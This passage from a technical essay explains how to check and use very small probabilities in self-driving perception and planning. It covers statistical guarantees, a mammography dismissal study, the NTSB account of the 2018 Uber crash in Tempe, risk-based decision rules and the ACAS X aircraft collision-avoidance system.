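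Showing that the detector overlooks almost nobody is the harder part of the problem, because it requires a large random sample of the objects the detector did not flag. The zero-event bound applies to that sample too. An engineer who finds nobody among the 10,000 unflagged objects can conclude only that the other 9.9 million contain fewer than about 3,000 people.

*Importance weighting* extends the idea to test conditions. If a situation makes up a share f of real driving and a share g of the test, each object from that situation gets a weight w = f/g. Suppose night driving is 10% of real driving but half of the test. Night objects then get a weight of 0.2 and day objects 1.8. To check calibration in a range of predictions, the engineer compares the weighted share of people with the weighted average prediction:

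share of people = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ

The weights are right only if the engineer knows both shares and the objects within each situation are typical of that situation on the road. Weighting can't correct for a situation the test leaves out. Very uneven weights also reduce the effective number of cases, which for a common outcome is roughly (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². In this example, 10,000 test objects count as about 6,100. The test is still worthwhile if most errors occur at night.

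Engineers can simulate as many dangerous encounters as they want, but to estimate a crash rate, the encounters must happen as often in the simulator as they do on the road. *TeraSim* (2025) simulated ordinary traffic around Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 runs. It estimated 0.00416 crashes per mile, about 2,000 times the human rate it used for comparison. Traditional simulators, which replay a fixed list of scenarios, cannot easily provide a crash rate because nobody knows how often each scenario occurs.

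But the researchers gave the planning software the true positions of all surrounding objects. The simulation therefore left out perception errors, including every case in which a network assigns a probability of 0.01% to a person who is there. To include such cases, a simulator must produce camera images that mislead the network as often as real ones do. The engineer can test this for common errors by comparing error rates in the simulator and on the road, but has to assume that the match extends to rare errors.

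*Extreme value theory* extrapolates from near misses. It needs a quantity that measures how close an encounter came to disaster, such as the braking required to avoid a collision. Above a high limit u, a generalized Pareto curve describes many such quantities well:

P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ and the shape ξ both come from the data. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 requires braking above 4 metres per second squared, the car can manage 8, and σ is 1. The estimated chance that an encounter requires more braking than the car can manage then depends heavily on ξ:

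| Shape ξ | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.00003% |
| 0 | 0.0018% |
| 0.2 | 0.0053% |

Collecting 100 encounters above the limit would take about 100,000 encounters in all, and the estimate of ξ would still typically be off by 0.1. All three values therefore fit the same data, although the highest estimate is about 165 times the lowest.

The method also assumes that disasters are more extreme versions of the observed near misses. An engineer could apply it to the network's logits for known people to estimate how many fall below the car's threshold, much as researchers extrapolate to very rare outputs of language models. This might work for people gradually obscured by fog, but it would not work for people in carnival costumes if the engineer's data contain no costumes, because those people are not more extreme versions of the near misses in the data.

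### Guaranteeing a miss rate without trusting the probabilities

If the engineer can't establish that a predicted 0.01% is accurate, they can treat the network's output as a score rather than a probability and set a limit on the share of people the car misses. To do this, they collect examples of people that weren't in the training data and choose a stopping threshold low enough that the car would have stopped for almost all of them.

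*Conformal risk control* does this for an average. If k of n people score below a threshold, the method permits that threshold when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable miss rate. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next person as a miss. For a limit of 1%, the engineer needs at least 99 people, with none below the threshold. With 999 people, nine may be below it.

The guarantee is that the car will miss a new person with probability at most 1%, averaged over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. The actual sample may be unlucky. If the engineer has 99 people and sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%.

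*Learn then Test* adds a confidence level. For each possible threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the miss rate is too high, and permits only thresholds for which the data reject it. If the car missed 1% of people, the chance of no misses in 299 tests would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just below 5%. The engineer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% after testing 299 people without a miss. If the car misses one person, the engineer needs to test 473 people. At a base rate of 0.01%, a random sample would have to contain about three million objects to include 299 people.

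Testing many thresholds on the same people makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) describes one remedy, which is to fix the order of the tests in advance and stop at the first failure. The car's engineer would start at zero, where the car stops for everything, and raise the threshold step by step.

*Neyman–Pearson classification* looks for the rule with the fewest false alarms among those that keep the miss rate below a limit. When the two kinds of object look very similar, that rule may still produce too many false alarms. Rava and Gang therefore let the system leave difficult cases undecided. On data about repeat offending, they set a limit of 25% on both error rates. The usual method kept one error rate low, but the other was well above 25%. When the system could leave cases undecided, both rates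 were typically below the limit.

When a case is undecided, the car could slow down and look again. Rava and Gang calculate error rates only among the cases that the system decides, because a system can make few errors by rarely deciding. If a car stops for 90 of 1,000 people, drives past 10 and slows down for the other 900, it misses 1% of all the people but 10% of those it made a decision about.

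A limit on the miss rate still holds if people become more or less common, as long as they look the same to the network. The engineer can therefore search for people wherever they are easiest to find. But the 299 must be representative of the people the car will meet, and a test using only pedestrians at well-lit crossings would be too easy.

These methods control misses even when the network is bad, but a bad network can do this by making the car stop for everything. They also ignore how much harm misses and needless stops cause, so a threshold that limits misses to 1% could be far above or far below the one that minimises expected harm. The engineer still needs trustworthy probabilities, or a count of the false alarms, to find out which.

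### Certified dismissal in breast screening

Shafie and colleagues applied a related guarantee to mammograms, most of which show no cancer, to find examinations that a computer could dismiss without a radiologist reading them. They used two public datasets. One, from Newfoundland and Labrador, had 149 cancers among 5,997 examinations. The other, RSNA, from the United States and Australia, had 486 among 11,913. The system gives each examination the score of its highest-scoring image, so it dismisses an examination only if every image scores below the threshold.

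Their training method recalculates a provisional dismissal threshold after each pass through the data, and penalises the network when an image with cancer scores below that threshold or slightly above it. They compared it with ordinary training on log loss and with a version that kept the provisional threshold fixed. Each final threshold came from 20% of the examinations and was meant to keep at least 98% of cancers for the radiologist. The other 80% gave these results:

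| Data | Training | Dismissed | Upper limit on cancer rate among dismissed (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland | log loss | target not met | – |
| Newfoundland | fixed threshold | 15.45% | 0.89% |
| Newfoundland | updated threshold | 19.74% | 0.70% |
| RSNA | log loss | 7.04% | 2.37% |
| RSNA | fixed threshold | 9.91% | 1.69% |
| RSNA | updated threshold | 14.31% | 1.06% |
| Trained on RSNA, used in Newfoundland | log loss | target not met | – |
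| Trained on RSNA, used in Newfoundland | updated threshold | 12.95% | 1.06% |

The new method dismissed the most examinations each time, even though it ranked the RSNA examinations slightly worse overall than the alternatives did. Shafie and colleagues chose the threshold for the last two rows on Newfoundland data, so a hospital that wanted to use the system would need its own labelled examinations.

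The certified limit applies to the cancer rate among dismissed examinations, not to the share of cancers that the system misses. The best Newfoundland result corresponds to one cancer among about 947 dismissed examinations, and the test data contained 119 cancers in total. One miss in 119 is a miss rate of 0.8%, but the 99% upper confidence limit on that rate is 5.4%. The system therefore met the study's target of missing no more than 2% of cancers in the test data, but the study did not show that it would do so on future examinations.

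The limit on the cancer rate also depends on how common cancer is. Cancer is overrepresented in the RSNA data, at about 4% of examinations. The figures are consistent with six cancers among about 1,364 dismissed examinations, or 0.44%. In a population where 0.5% of examinations show cancer, about 0.05% of those the same system dismissed would be cancers, provided the cancers and healthy breasts looked the same as in the RSNA data.

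I would treat the certificate as a demonstration of the method rather than evidence for a particular product. The pooled scores came from five separately trained networks, while a hospital would use one. In Newfoundland, the threshold depended on about 30 cancers, so a single unusual case could have moved it. The study was retrospective and did not measure effects on radiologists' work or on patients. Certifying a cancer rate below 0.01% at the same confidence level would take about 46,000 dismissed examinations with no cancers. If a fifth of examinations are dismissed, that means screening about 230,000 women.

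All of these guarantees apply on average to a population like the one sampled, not to each case separately, and they no longer hold if that population changes. Suppose 5% of the people a car meets are wearing dark clothes at night, and the car fails to detect a fifth of them but detects everyone else. Its overall miss rate is 1%, as guaranteed, but a person in dark clothes at night has a one-in-five chance of going undetected. The engineer could also require a miss rate below 1% for that group, but would then need a sample with 299 people in dark clothes at night. If only 0.01% of objects are people, a random sample would need about 60 million objects to include that many.

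## Carrying small probabilities from perception to the planner

A probability that has been this expensive to check is useful only if it reaches the software that decides whether to brake. In most automated cars, that software comes last in a chain of programs, and each program can discard information that the next one needs:

| Stage | Task | How it can lose a small probability |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | finds regions of an image or laser scan that may contain an object | drops regions with low scores, and all but the best of several overlapping regions |
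| Classification | gives each object a probability for every class | passes on only the top label |
| Tracking | links detections in successive frames into one moving object | drops objects it has not yet confirmed |
| Motion prediction | estimates where each object will go | considers only the typical paths for the top label |
| Planning | chooses a path and a speed | cannot weigh a risk it never received |

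Suppose the car's action threshold is 0.1%, but the detector discards everything with a score below 5%. The planner never receives objects scored between 0.1% and 5%, so the car behaves as if its threshold were 5%. That threshold would be right if a miss were only 19 times as bad as a needless stop.

Detectors also often propose several overlapping boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it too much. If a woman is pushing a bicycle, the detector might give "bicycle" 60% and "person" 30% for almost the same area. Some versions compare boxes of different classes and would delete the "person" box.

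The next loss of information occurs when the classifier's output passes to the software that predicts motion. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) notes that this software usually receives only the most likely class and position of each object.

A tracker may also wait for three detections in five frames before it reports an object. If the detector has an independent 20% chance of detecting a half-hidden child in each frame, it will detect the child at least once in five frames 67% of the time, but the tracker will report the child only 6% of the time. Engineers use these shortcuts because they save computing time and prevent many false alarms.

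### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave its final account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and described the software in its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

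The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. Its label for her then kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | left lane and static, alternating |
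| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the woman's tracking history and treated her as a new object. Without a history, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If an object kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, the software predicted that it would travel along its lane. The software always treated objects labelled "other" as static, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

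The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even with that label, it might not have predicted her path, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured movement, and only while the label stayed the same.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

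When the second was over, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design did not allow hard braking merely to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The delay probably did less harm than the late recognition. The software could not brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increase its braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if the car had started braking within these limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Braking immediately as hard as the road's grip allowed might just have stopped it in time.

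#### Findings on the operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds until one second before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

The board also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators. The board said that the woman, whose blood contained methamphetamine,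 also contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk, as did Arizona's transport department by not supervising testing sufficiently.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

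#### Would several hypotheses have helped?

The board's timeline gives labels and predicted paths but no class probabilities. The probability of "pedestrian" could have been 0.01% or 40% when the software labeled the object "bicycle". The crash is therefore not evidence that the car ignored an accurate small probability.

The evidence is stronger that keeping her tracking history would have helped. Judging by the width of the road, she walked about 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds before impact, an average of 1.6 metres per second. A tracker that kept her earlier positions could have predicted that she would enter the car's lane, whatever label it gave her. Within its braking limits, the car could have stopped if it had started braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, which left roughly 3.5 seconds to detect the danger.

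After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and removed the braking delay. In Uber's own simulation with the September 2018 version, the car correctly identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. But the new version differed in several ways and also labeled her correctly, so the simulation can't show how much keeping the history alone would have helped.

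We can only infer that keeping several labels with their probabilities would have prevented the crash. A planner that considered both "cyclist riding along the lane" and "person crossing" could have slowed early. But it would also have slowed for many cyclists who were just riding along the lane, and Uber was already worried about false alarms.

### Five frames and one parked van

A tracker that keeps an object's history has to combine the probabilities from successive frames, and it can easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose one in ten objects at a certain kind of place is a person, so the probability starts at 10%. Each of five frames, taken alone, would lower it to 1%. The odds would fall from 1/9 to 1/99, so each frame divides them by 11. If the tracker treats the frames as independent, it divides by 11 five times:

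odds = (1/9) × (1/11)⁵ ≈ 0.0000007

This is a probability of about 0.00007%, so the car drives on. But if a parked van hides most of the object in all five frames, the last four add no information to the first. The probability is then still 1%, ten times the threshold, and the regret from driving on is equivalent to about nine needless stops.

The truth usually lies between these extremes. Suppose a harmless object always produces the low score, and some people produce it in every frame because something hides them throughout. The detector gives other people the low score independently from frame to frame, and each single frame still lowers the probability to 1%. After five frames, the probability depends on how many people stay hidden:

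| Share of people hidden in all five frames | Probability of a person |
|---|---|
| none | 0.00007% |
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.55% |
| 9.1% | 1% |

The car should stop even if only one person in 100 stays hidden. More frames from the same position would hardly change this, because they cannot rule out a person hidden in all of them.

The same mistake can also cause false alarms. If a reflection raises the probability from 10% to 30% in each of five frames, treating the frames as independent gives a combined probability of 99%.

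Real classification errors persist from frame to frame. In a large Lyft driving dataset, Ivanovic and colleagues found that the most likely class changed at least once for 2.1% of the tracked objects. They then took a majority vote over five frames, or half a second. This would have removed most of the errors if they had been brief and independent, but it corrected only 1–3% of them.

The tracker can estimate whether something is blocking the view, and count further frames as new evidence only when the view changes. A simpler remedy is to multiply each frame's change in the logit by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen on held-out data. For the five frames with the van, the right factor is 1/5. An engineer then has to check calibration on whole tracks instead of single frames.

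### Proposals for passing uncertainty forward

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) proposed that every component should accept probability distributions as input and produce them as output. It cited a fatal crash in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and passed the error to the software that planned the car's motion.

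They illustrated the proposal with a hypothetical oncoming car that is about to turn across the road. The perception software fails to detect that the car is indicating and is in the turning lane. If the software passes on only its most likely answers, the next component predicts that the car will go straight. If it also passes on its uncertainty, the planner can allow for a turn.

McAllister and colleagues recommended estimating these uncertainties with Bayesian deep learning, which considers many possible settings of a network's weights instead of one. A practical approximation is to run the network several times with different parts randomly switched off and measure how much the outputs vary. They warned that existing approximations can underestimate uncertainty by assuming too much independence, the same mistake made with the five frames.

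Four years later, Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) reported in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* that most methods for predicting motion still used only the most likely values for each object's measured state, such as its position. They found that the resulting predictions were often overconfident, and trained a network to account for uncertainty in the state.

#### Passing on every class probability

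HAICU, a system by Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, does the same for classes by taking the probability of every class as input, along with each object's position and speed. The team needed test data with realistic uncertainty about the classes, but in the Lyft data one class nearly always had a probability close to 100%, even for objects whose label later changed. They therefore released PUP, a dataset of 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo with unfiltered class probabilities.

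On PUP, HAICU's predicted positions over the next three seconds were off by an average of 0.65 metres. A version that received only the top label was off by 0.69 metres, and the older Trajectron++ by 0.75 metres. On the Lyft data, the full probabilities made almost no difference (0.43 against 0.44 metres). These averages don't show whether HAICU handles rare dangers better.

The class probabilities in PUP may also be poorly calibrated. Their average entropy was 1.10 for cars and 1.44 for pedestrians, and three equally likely classes would give about 1.10. But the classifier's top label was right 96.8% of the time on a separate test set from the same region. Fully calibrated probabilities with that accuracy would have an average entropy of at most about 0.2, so these seem far too spread out. A planner that stops whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.1% might then stop for many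 cars.

#### A test with a planner

Better predictions matter only if they improve the driving. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, connected HAICU and Trajectron++ to the same planner. They tested both in nuPlan, a simulator in which other road users react to the car and its earlier decisions affect what happens next. They also tested a simple rule that assumes everyone keeps moving at the same velocity. The overall scores, where higher is better, were:

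| Prediction method | Looking 3 seconds ahead | Looking 8 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's advantage to its use of class uncertainty, but nuPlan supplies no class probabilities, so HAICU had none to pass on in this test. The advantage may instead come from HAICU's design, which beat Trajectron++ in the earlier PUP results even when it received only the top label.

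The experiment is better evidence that planners need good estimates of where other road users might be. When Shah and colleagues multiplied the variances of HAICU's predicted positions by five, its score fell from 0.73 to 0.64. Dividing them by three raised the score to 0.77, which is within the margin of error, but also shortened the average time to a possible collision from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds. (The unchanged version scored 0.73 here and 0.79 in the main comparison, so small differences mean little.)

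### People missing from the list

HAICU predicts motion only for objects the detector has listed, so it can't help with a person the detector missed. *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird's-Eye-View* (Kängsepp and Kull, 2022) proposes that the perception software also report the probability that each stretch of road contains an undetected object. The planner could then slow the car in fog even when the detector hasn't located anyone.

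They used FIERY, a network that turns images from six cameras into an overhead map of 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide. They trained it to give the probability that a pedestrian occupies each cell. Their software lists likely pedestrians using a cut-off of 1%. To estimate the risk from pedestrians who aren't on the list, it removes the listed ones from the map, adds up the remaining probabilities in a region and divides by five, because a pedestrian typically covers about five cells.

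Suppose the region is 20 metres long and 10 metres wide, and each of its 800 cells has a probability of 0.01%. Every cell is far below the 1% cut-off, so the list is empty. But the probabilities add up to 8%, and dividing by five gives a 1.6% chance that a pedestrian is in the region, which is 16 times the car's threshold for stopping.

Kängsepp and Kull tested their method on a region of this size in front of the car. The uncorrected estimates were mostly too low. Recalibrating each cell reduced the cells' ECE from 0.00035 to 0.000013 but raised the ECE for the whole region from 0.011 to 0.069. Directly recalibrating the estimate for the region reduced the region's ECE to 0.003. Calibrated inputs therefore don't guarantee a calibrated result, so engineers have to check the calibration of the estimate that the planner uses.

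The test had only 30 undetected pedestrians in 4,096 frames, or about one in 137. An ECE of 0.003 is large compared with that rate, and some of the 30 may be the same person in successive frames. Kängsepp and Kull say that more data are needed. Their results support reporting the probability of an undetected pedestrian, but they don't show that an estimate of 0.1% would be accurate.

### Networks without a list of objects

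Some driving systems replace several or all links of the chain with one network trained *end to end*, for example to turn camera images directly into a planned path. Such a network doesn't have to reduce each object to a single label, but it may not produce a probability that an object is a person that anyone can check. Ivanovic and colleagues point out that systems combining detection, tracking and prediction generally use class probabilities only implicitly, which makes the effects of uncertainty hard to analyse.

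McAllister and colleagues favoured end-to-end training because components can work better when engineers optimise them together. They also wanted each major stage of the network to produce outputs that people can understand, such as the class of every part of the image. An engineer could calibrate these outputs, but the network might not use them to choose its path. If the planner has learned to ignore small probabilities, an accurate 1% will not affect the path it chooses.

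An engineer can test the connection in HAICU by changing the class probabilities by hand. When Ivanovic and colleagues set every road user to "pedestrian", HAICU predicted that they would all move at walking speed. If a network doesn't take class probabilities as input, the engineer can change the scene instead, for example by adding figures of varying visibility to recorded images and noting when the car starts to brake.

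The engineer can then estimate how often such faint figures are people on the road. If the car brakes hard only when at least 20% of similar figures are people, it behaves as if a miss were four times as bad as a needless stop, even if its designers intended a ratio of 1,000.

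## Choosing an action from tail probabilities

Even a planner that receives an accurate probability needs a rule for acting on it. The two-action threshold of 0.1% suits a car that can only drive on or stop hard, but a real car can also slow down. Suppose slowing costs 0.01 in every case, whether or not the object is a person, and cuts the harm to a person by 80%. If p is the probability of a person, the expected costs are

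drive on: 1,000p

slow: 0.01 + 200p

stop: 1 − p

Slowing has a lower expected loss than driving on when 800p > 0.01, so when p is above 0.00125%. Stopping has a lower expected loss than slowing when 201p > 0.99, so when p is above about 0.49%.

| Probability of a person | Drive on | Slow | Stop | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.012 | almost 1 | drive on |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.03 | almost 1 | slow |
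| 0.1% | 1 | 0.21 | 0.999 | slow |
| 1% | 10 | 2.01 | 0.99 | stop |
| 49% | 490 | 98 | 0.51 | stop |

The car should now slow for an object at 0.01%. If the fleet meets a million such objects, slowing for all of them gives a total loss of 30,000, compared with 100,000 for driving on and 999,900 for stopping.

A milder action also limits the damage from an underestimate. If the network gives 0.01% to an object whose true probability is 1%, the car slows when it should stop, and the regret is 1.02. With only two actions, it would have driven on, and the regret would have been 9.01. The opposite error, predicting 1% when the true probability is 0.01%, has a slightly higher regret than with two actions (0.97 instead of 0.90), because the car stops when it should slow, and slowing has a lower expected loss than driving on.

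The lower threshold is harder to check than the old one. To show that a group lies below 0.00125%, an engineer would need about 240,000 independent objects, none of them a person. The engineer could instead drop this threshold and have the car slow for everything below 0.49%, at a regret of at most 0.01 per object. For a car that meets 1,000 ambiguous objects an hour, the regret is equivalent to at most ten needless hard stops an hour. The engineer can then decide whether avoiding that regret justifies collecting the data.

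In *Design and Evaluation of Object Classifiers for Probabilistic Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Ullah, Fan and Wongpiromsarn describe a similar car that stops, keeps its speed or accelerates near a crosswalk. They worry that with a threshold of 0.6, predictions of 0.5999 and 0.6001 lead to different actions, although nobody can expect predictions to be that precise. If the threshold is chosen by comparing expected losses, the switch is harmless because the two actions have almost the same expected loss near the threshold.

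Ullah and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate yes/no network for each threshold. They report better decisions than with an ordinary classifier, though they invented the training probabilities by blurring pictures of pedestrians and assigning 90% to a slight blur and 50% to a strong one. Because each network's training also builds in assumptions about how harmful each error is, the designers have to retrain it if they later decide that a miss is worse than they thought.

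### When a second look is worth the wait

Slowing also gives the car time to look again, which is useful only if the result could change what the car does. Suppose a second look from a new angle gives a positive result for 95% of people and 5% of harmless objects. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the object is a person by 19, and a negative result divides them by 19.

For an object at 0.4%, the best immediate action is to slow, at an expected cost of 0.81. If the car looks first, a positive result raises the probability to 7.1% and the car stops. A negative result lowers it to 0.02% and the car slows. The expected cost with the second look is

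0.996 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.946 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 0.05 × 200 ≈ 0.10

The terms are the losses from needless stops, from slowing after a negative result, and from the remaining harm to people the second look missed. Looking again therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.71 if waiting does no harm. If the delay makes it too late to help a fraction d of the people, it adds 3.96d to the expected loss. The car should look again first if d is below about 18%, and otherwise slow at once.

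At 49%, the second look is useless because the car would stop even after a negative result lowered the probability to 4.8%. The same calculation shows that this look can change the action only if the probability beforehand is between about 0.00007% and 8.6%. To be useful, the look must also provide new evidence, which another frame of the same parked van would not.

### Three rules that choose three different actions

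Planners commonly use tail probabilities in one of three ways. The rule applied so far minimises expected cost. If C(a, s) is the cost of action a in situation s, the planner chooses the action with the lowest value of

Σₛ P(s) × C(a, s)

A *chance constraint* instead limits the probability of harm. The planner minimises everyday costs, such as delay and discomfort, subject to

P(harm | a) ≤ ε

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst outcomes. If α is the share of outcomes that count as worst and X is the cost, then

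CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / α }

For the car, driving on has a CVaR of 1,000 × p/α as long as p is below α. Slowing has one of 0.01 + 200 × p/α, and stopping has one of 1. Given the same object at 0.01%, the three rules choose differently:

| Rule | Drive on | Slow | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.1 | 0.03 | almost 1 | slow |
| Chance constraint, ε = 0.1% | allowed | allowed | allowed | drive on |
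| CVaR, worst 1% of outcomes | 10 | 2.01 | 1 | stop |

With the chance constraint, the car drives on because the risk is within the limit and slowing has an everyday drawback. This rule doesn't account for the severity of harm either. Slowing helps the car meet the limit if it prevents 80% of collisions, but not if it makes every collision 80% less harmful.

#### How much error each rule tolerates

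When actions are chosen to minimize expected cost, an error in the predicted probability matters only if it changes the action, and the regret then grows with the ratio of the true probability to the threshold. Under a chance constraint, the size of the violation makes no difference, so a true probability of 0.11% breaks a limit of 0.1% just as one of 10% does. If the predictions are k times too low, the real risk can be k times the limit. If they are too high, the constraint can rule out every action except standing still.

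CVaR has a built-in margin for underestimates. It equals the highest expected cost obtainable by multiplying the probabilities of bad outcomes by up to 1/α and lowering the others to compensate. Using the worst 1% therefore treats a probability of 0.01% as if it could be 1%. The car then stops, which is right if the network's probability is a hundred times too low, but needless for nearly all of the million objects if the probability is accurate. Once the network's probability of a person exceeds 1%, errors above that level don't change the CVaR of driving on, because outcomes involving the person already make up the entire worst 1%.

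Planners often apply chance constraints to positions instead of classes. Shah and colleagues' planner represents another vehicle's predicted position as a two-dimensional normal distribution. It draws an ellipse that contains the vehicle with probability 1 − ε, enlarges it by the size of the cars and avoids the enlarged area. Before enlargement, the ellipse extends √(−2 ln ε) standard deviations from the centre, which is 3.0 for ε = 1% and 4.3 for ε = 0.01%.

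Errors in the predicted standard deviation matter more when the limit is small. If the true standard deviation is r times the predicted one, a limit of ε gives an actual chance of ε^(1/r²) that the vehicle is outside the ellipse. For r = 1.5, this chance is 13% with a limit of 1%, and 1.7% with a limit of 0.01%, which is 170 times the limit. The chance of a collision is lower, since a vehicle outside its ellipse is usually far from the car. For the same reason, the keep-out region is larger than the limit requires, although Shah and colleagues describe it as minimal.

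### Limits per cycle and per hour

A limit on the probability of harm also needs a period. Suppose a planner allows a risk of 0.01% in each planning cycle and replans ten times a second. An hour has 36,000 cycles, so if they were independent and each used its full allowance, the chance of at least one harmful event in an hour would be

1 − 0.9999³⁶'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

Successive cycles are far from independent. While the car approaches a parked van for ten seconds, the risk in all 100 cycles comes from the same child who might be behind it. If every situation lasted ten seconds and ended either in harm or safely, an hour would contain 360 separate risks, and the chance of harm would be 3.5%. Replanning lowers that chance further, because the car follows each plan for only a tenth of a second and can correct the rest. A regulator can therefore learn very little about the risk of an hour of driving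 from the per-cycle figure alone.

A single plan can also involve many separate risk limits. The planner of Shah and colleagues applies its limit separately to each nearby vehicle at each future step. With ten vehicles and ten steps, a 1% limit applies 100 times, so the separate risks could add up to 100% and the limit guarantees nothing about the whole plan.

A *risk budget* starts from the total. The engineer sets a limit Δ for a trip or an hour and divides it so that

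ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ ≤ Δ

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so a total risk budget can be divided among events whether or not they are independent. However, dividing it equally among cycles makes each share impractically small. A budget of 0.01% an hour allows each cycle a one in 360 million chance of harm, and checking that figure would take about a billion independent cases without harm. Dividing the budget among encounters instead avoids counting the same danger repeatedly.

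The risk budget doesn't have to be divided equally. Suppose a trip has a budget of 0.01% and includes two gaps in traffic, each with a risk of 0.008%. Waiting for a safer gap takes two minutes at the first junction and two seconds at the second. If each junction gets 0.005%, the car has to wait at both. If the first junction gets the whole budget, the car can take the gap there and wait only two seconds at the second. The planner must then subtract the risk it has already taken, or each new plan would start with a full budget.

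The best division of the risk budget trades time for risk at the same rate at every junction, since otherwise the car could save time by moving some of the risk from one junction to another. Keeping to a budget therefore amounts to minimizing expected cost, with the weight on harm determined by the limit. The probabilities must still be calibrated, because if they are ten times too low, the car can exceed its budget tenfold while appearing to stay within it.

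### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Aviation has a working system, ACAS X, that optimises over probabilities and penalties. It is the successor to TCAS, the equipment that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and a standard for the airliner version appeared in 2018. TCAS relies on rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers specified a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a penalty for each undesirable event. The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Alerts and changes to an earlier instruction have smaller penalties.

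A computer then works backwards from the closest approach. For each state s, such as a combination of altitudes, climb rates and time remaining, it calculates the expected cost of each instruction a:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost and s′ is a possible next state. The results form a large table. In flight, the system estimates the probability b(s) of each possible current state s about once a second and chooses the instruction a with the lowest Σₛ b(s) × Q(s, a).

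Suppose the penalty for an alert is a hundredth of the penalty for a near collision. An immediate alert is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point compared with waiting. The last term of the formula includes all later choices, so the value of waiting includes the option to alert a second later. The system can therefore stay silent in encounters that will probably resolve themselves. However, the calculation leaves out the benefit of actions that would reveal more about the other aircraft, because averaging the table values assumes that all doubt about the state will disappear after the next step.

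The designers simulated many encounters and adjusted the costs until the rates of collisions and alerts were acceptable, so the costs are settings of the system more than estimates of harm. In such simulations, ACAS X had fewer near collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS. This success doesn't transfer directly to cars. Airliners report their altitude by radio, so the main uncertainty is where they will go, which engineers can estimate from radar records of many real encounters. The car's network must also judge whether a dim shape is a person. A complete table for a street with twenty road users would be far too large to compute.

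### Whether better probabilities change the plan

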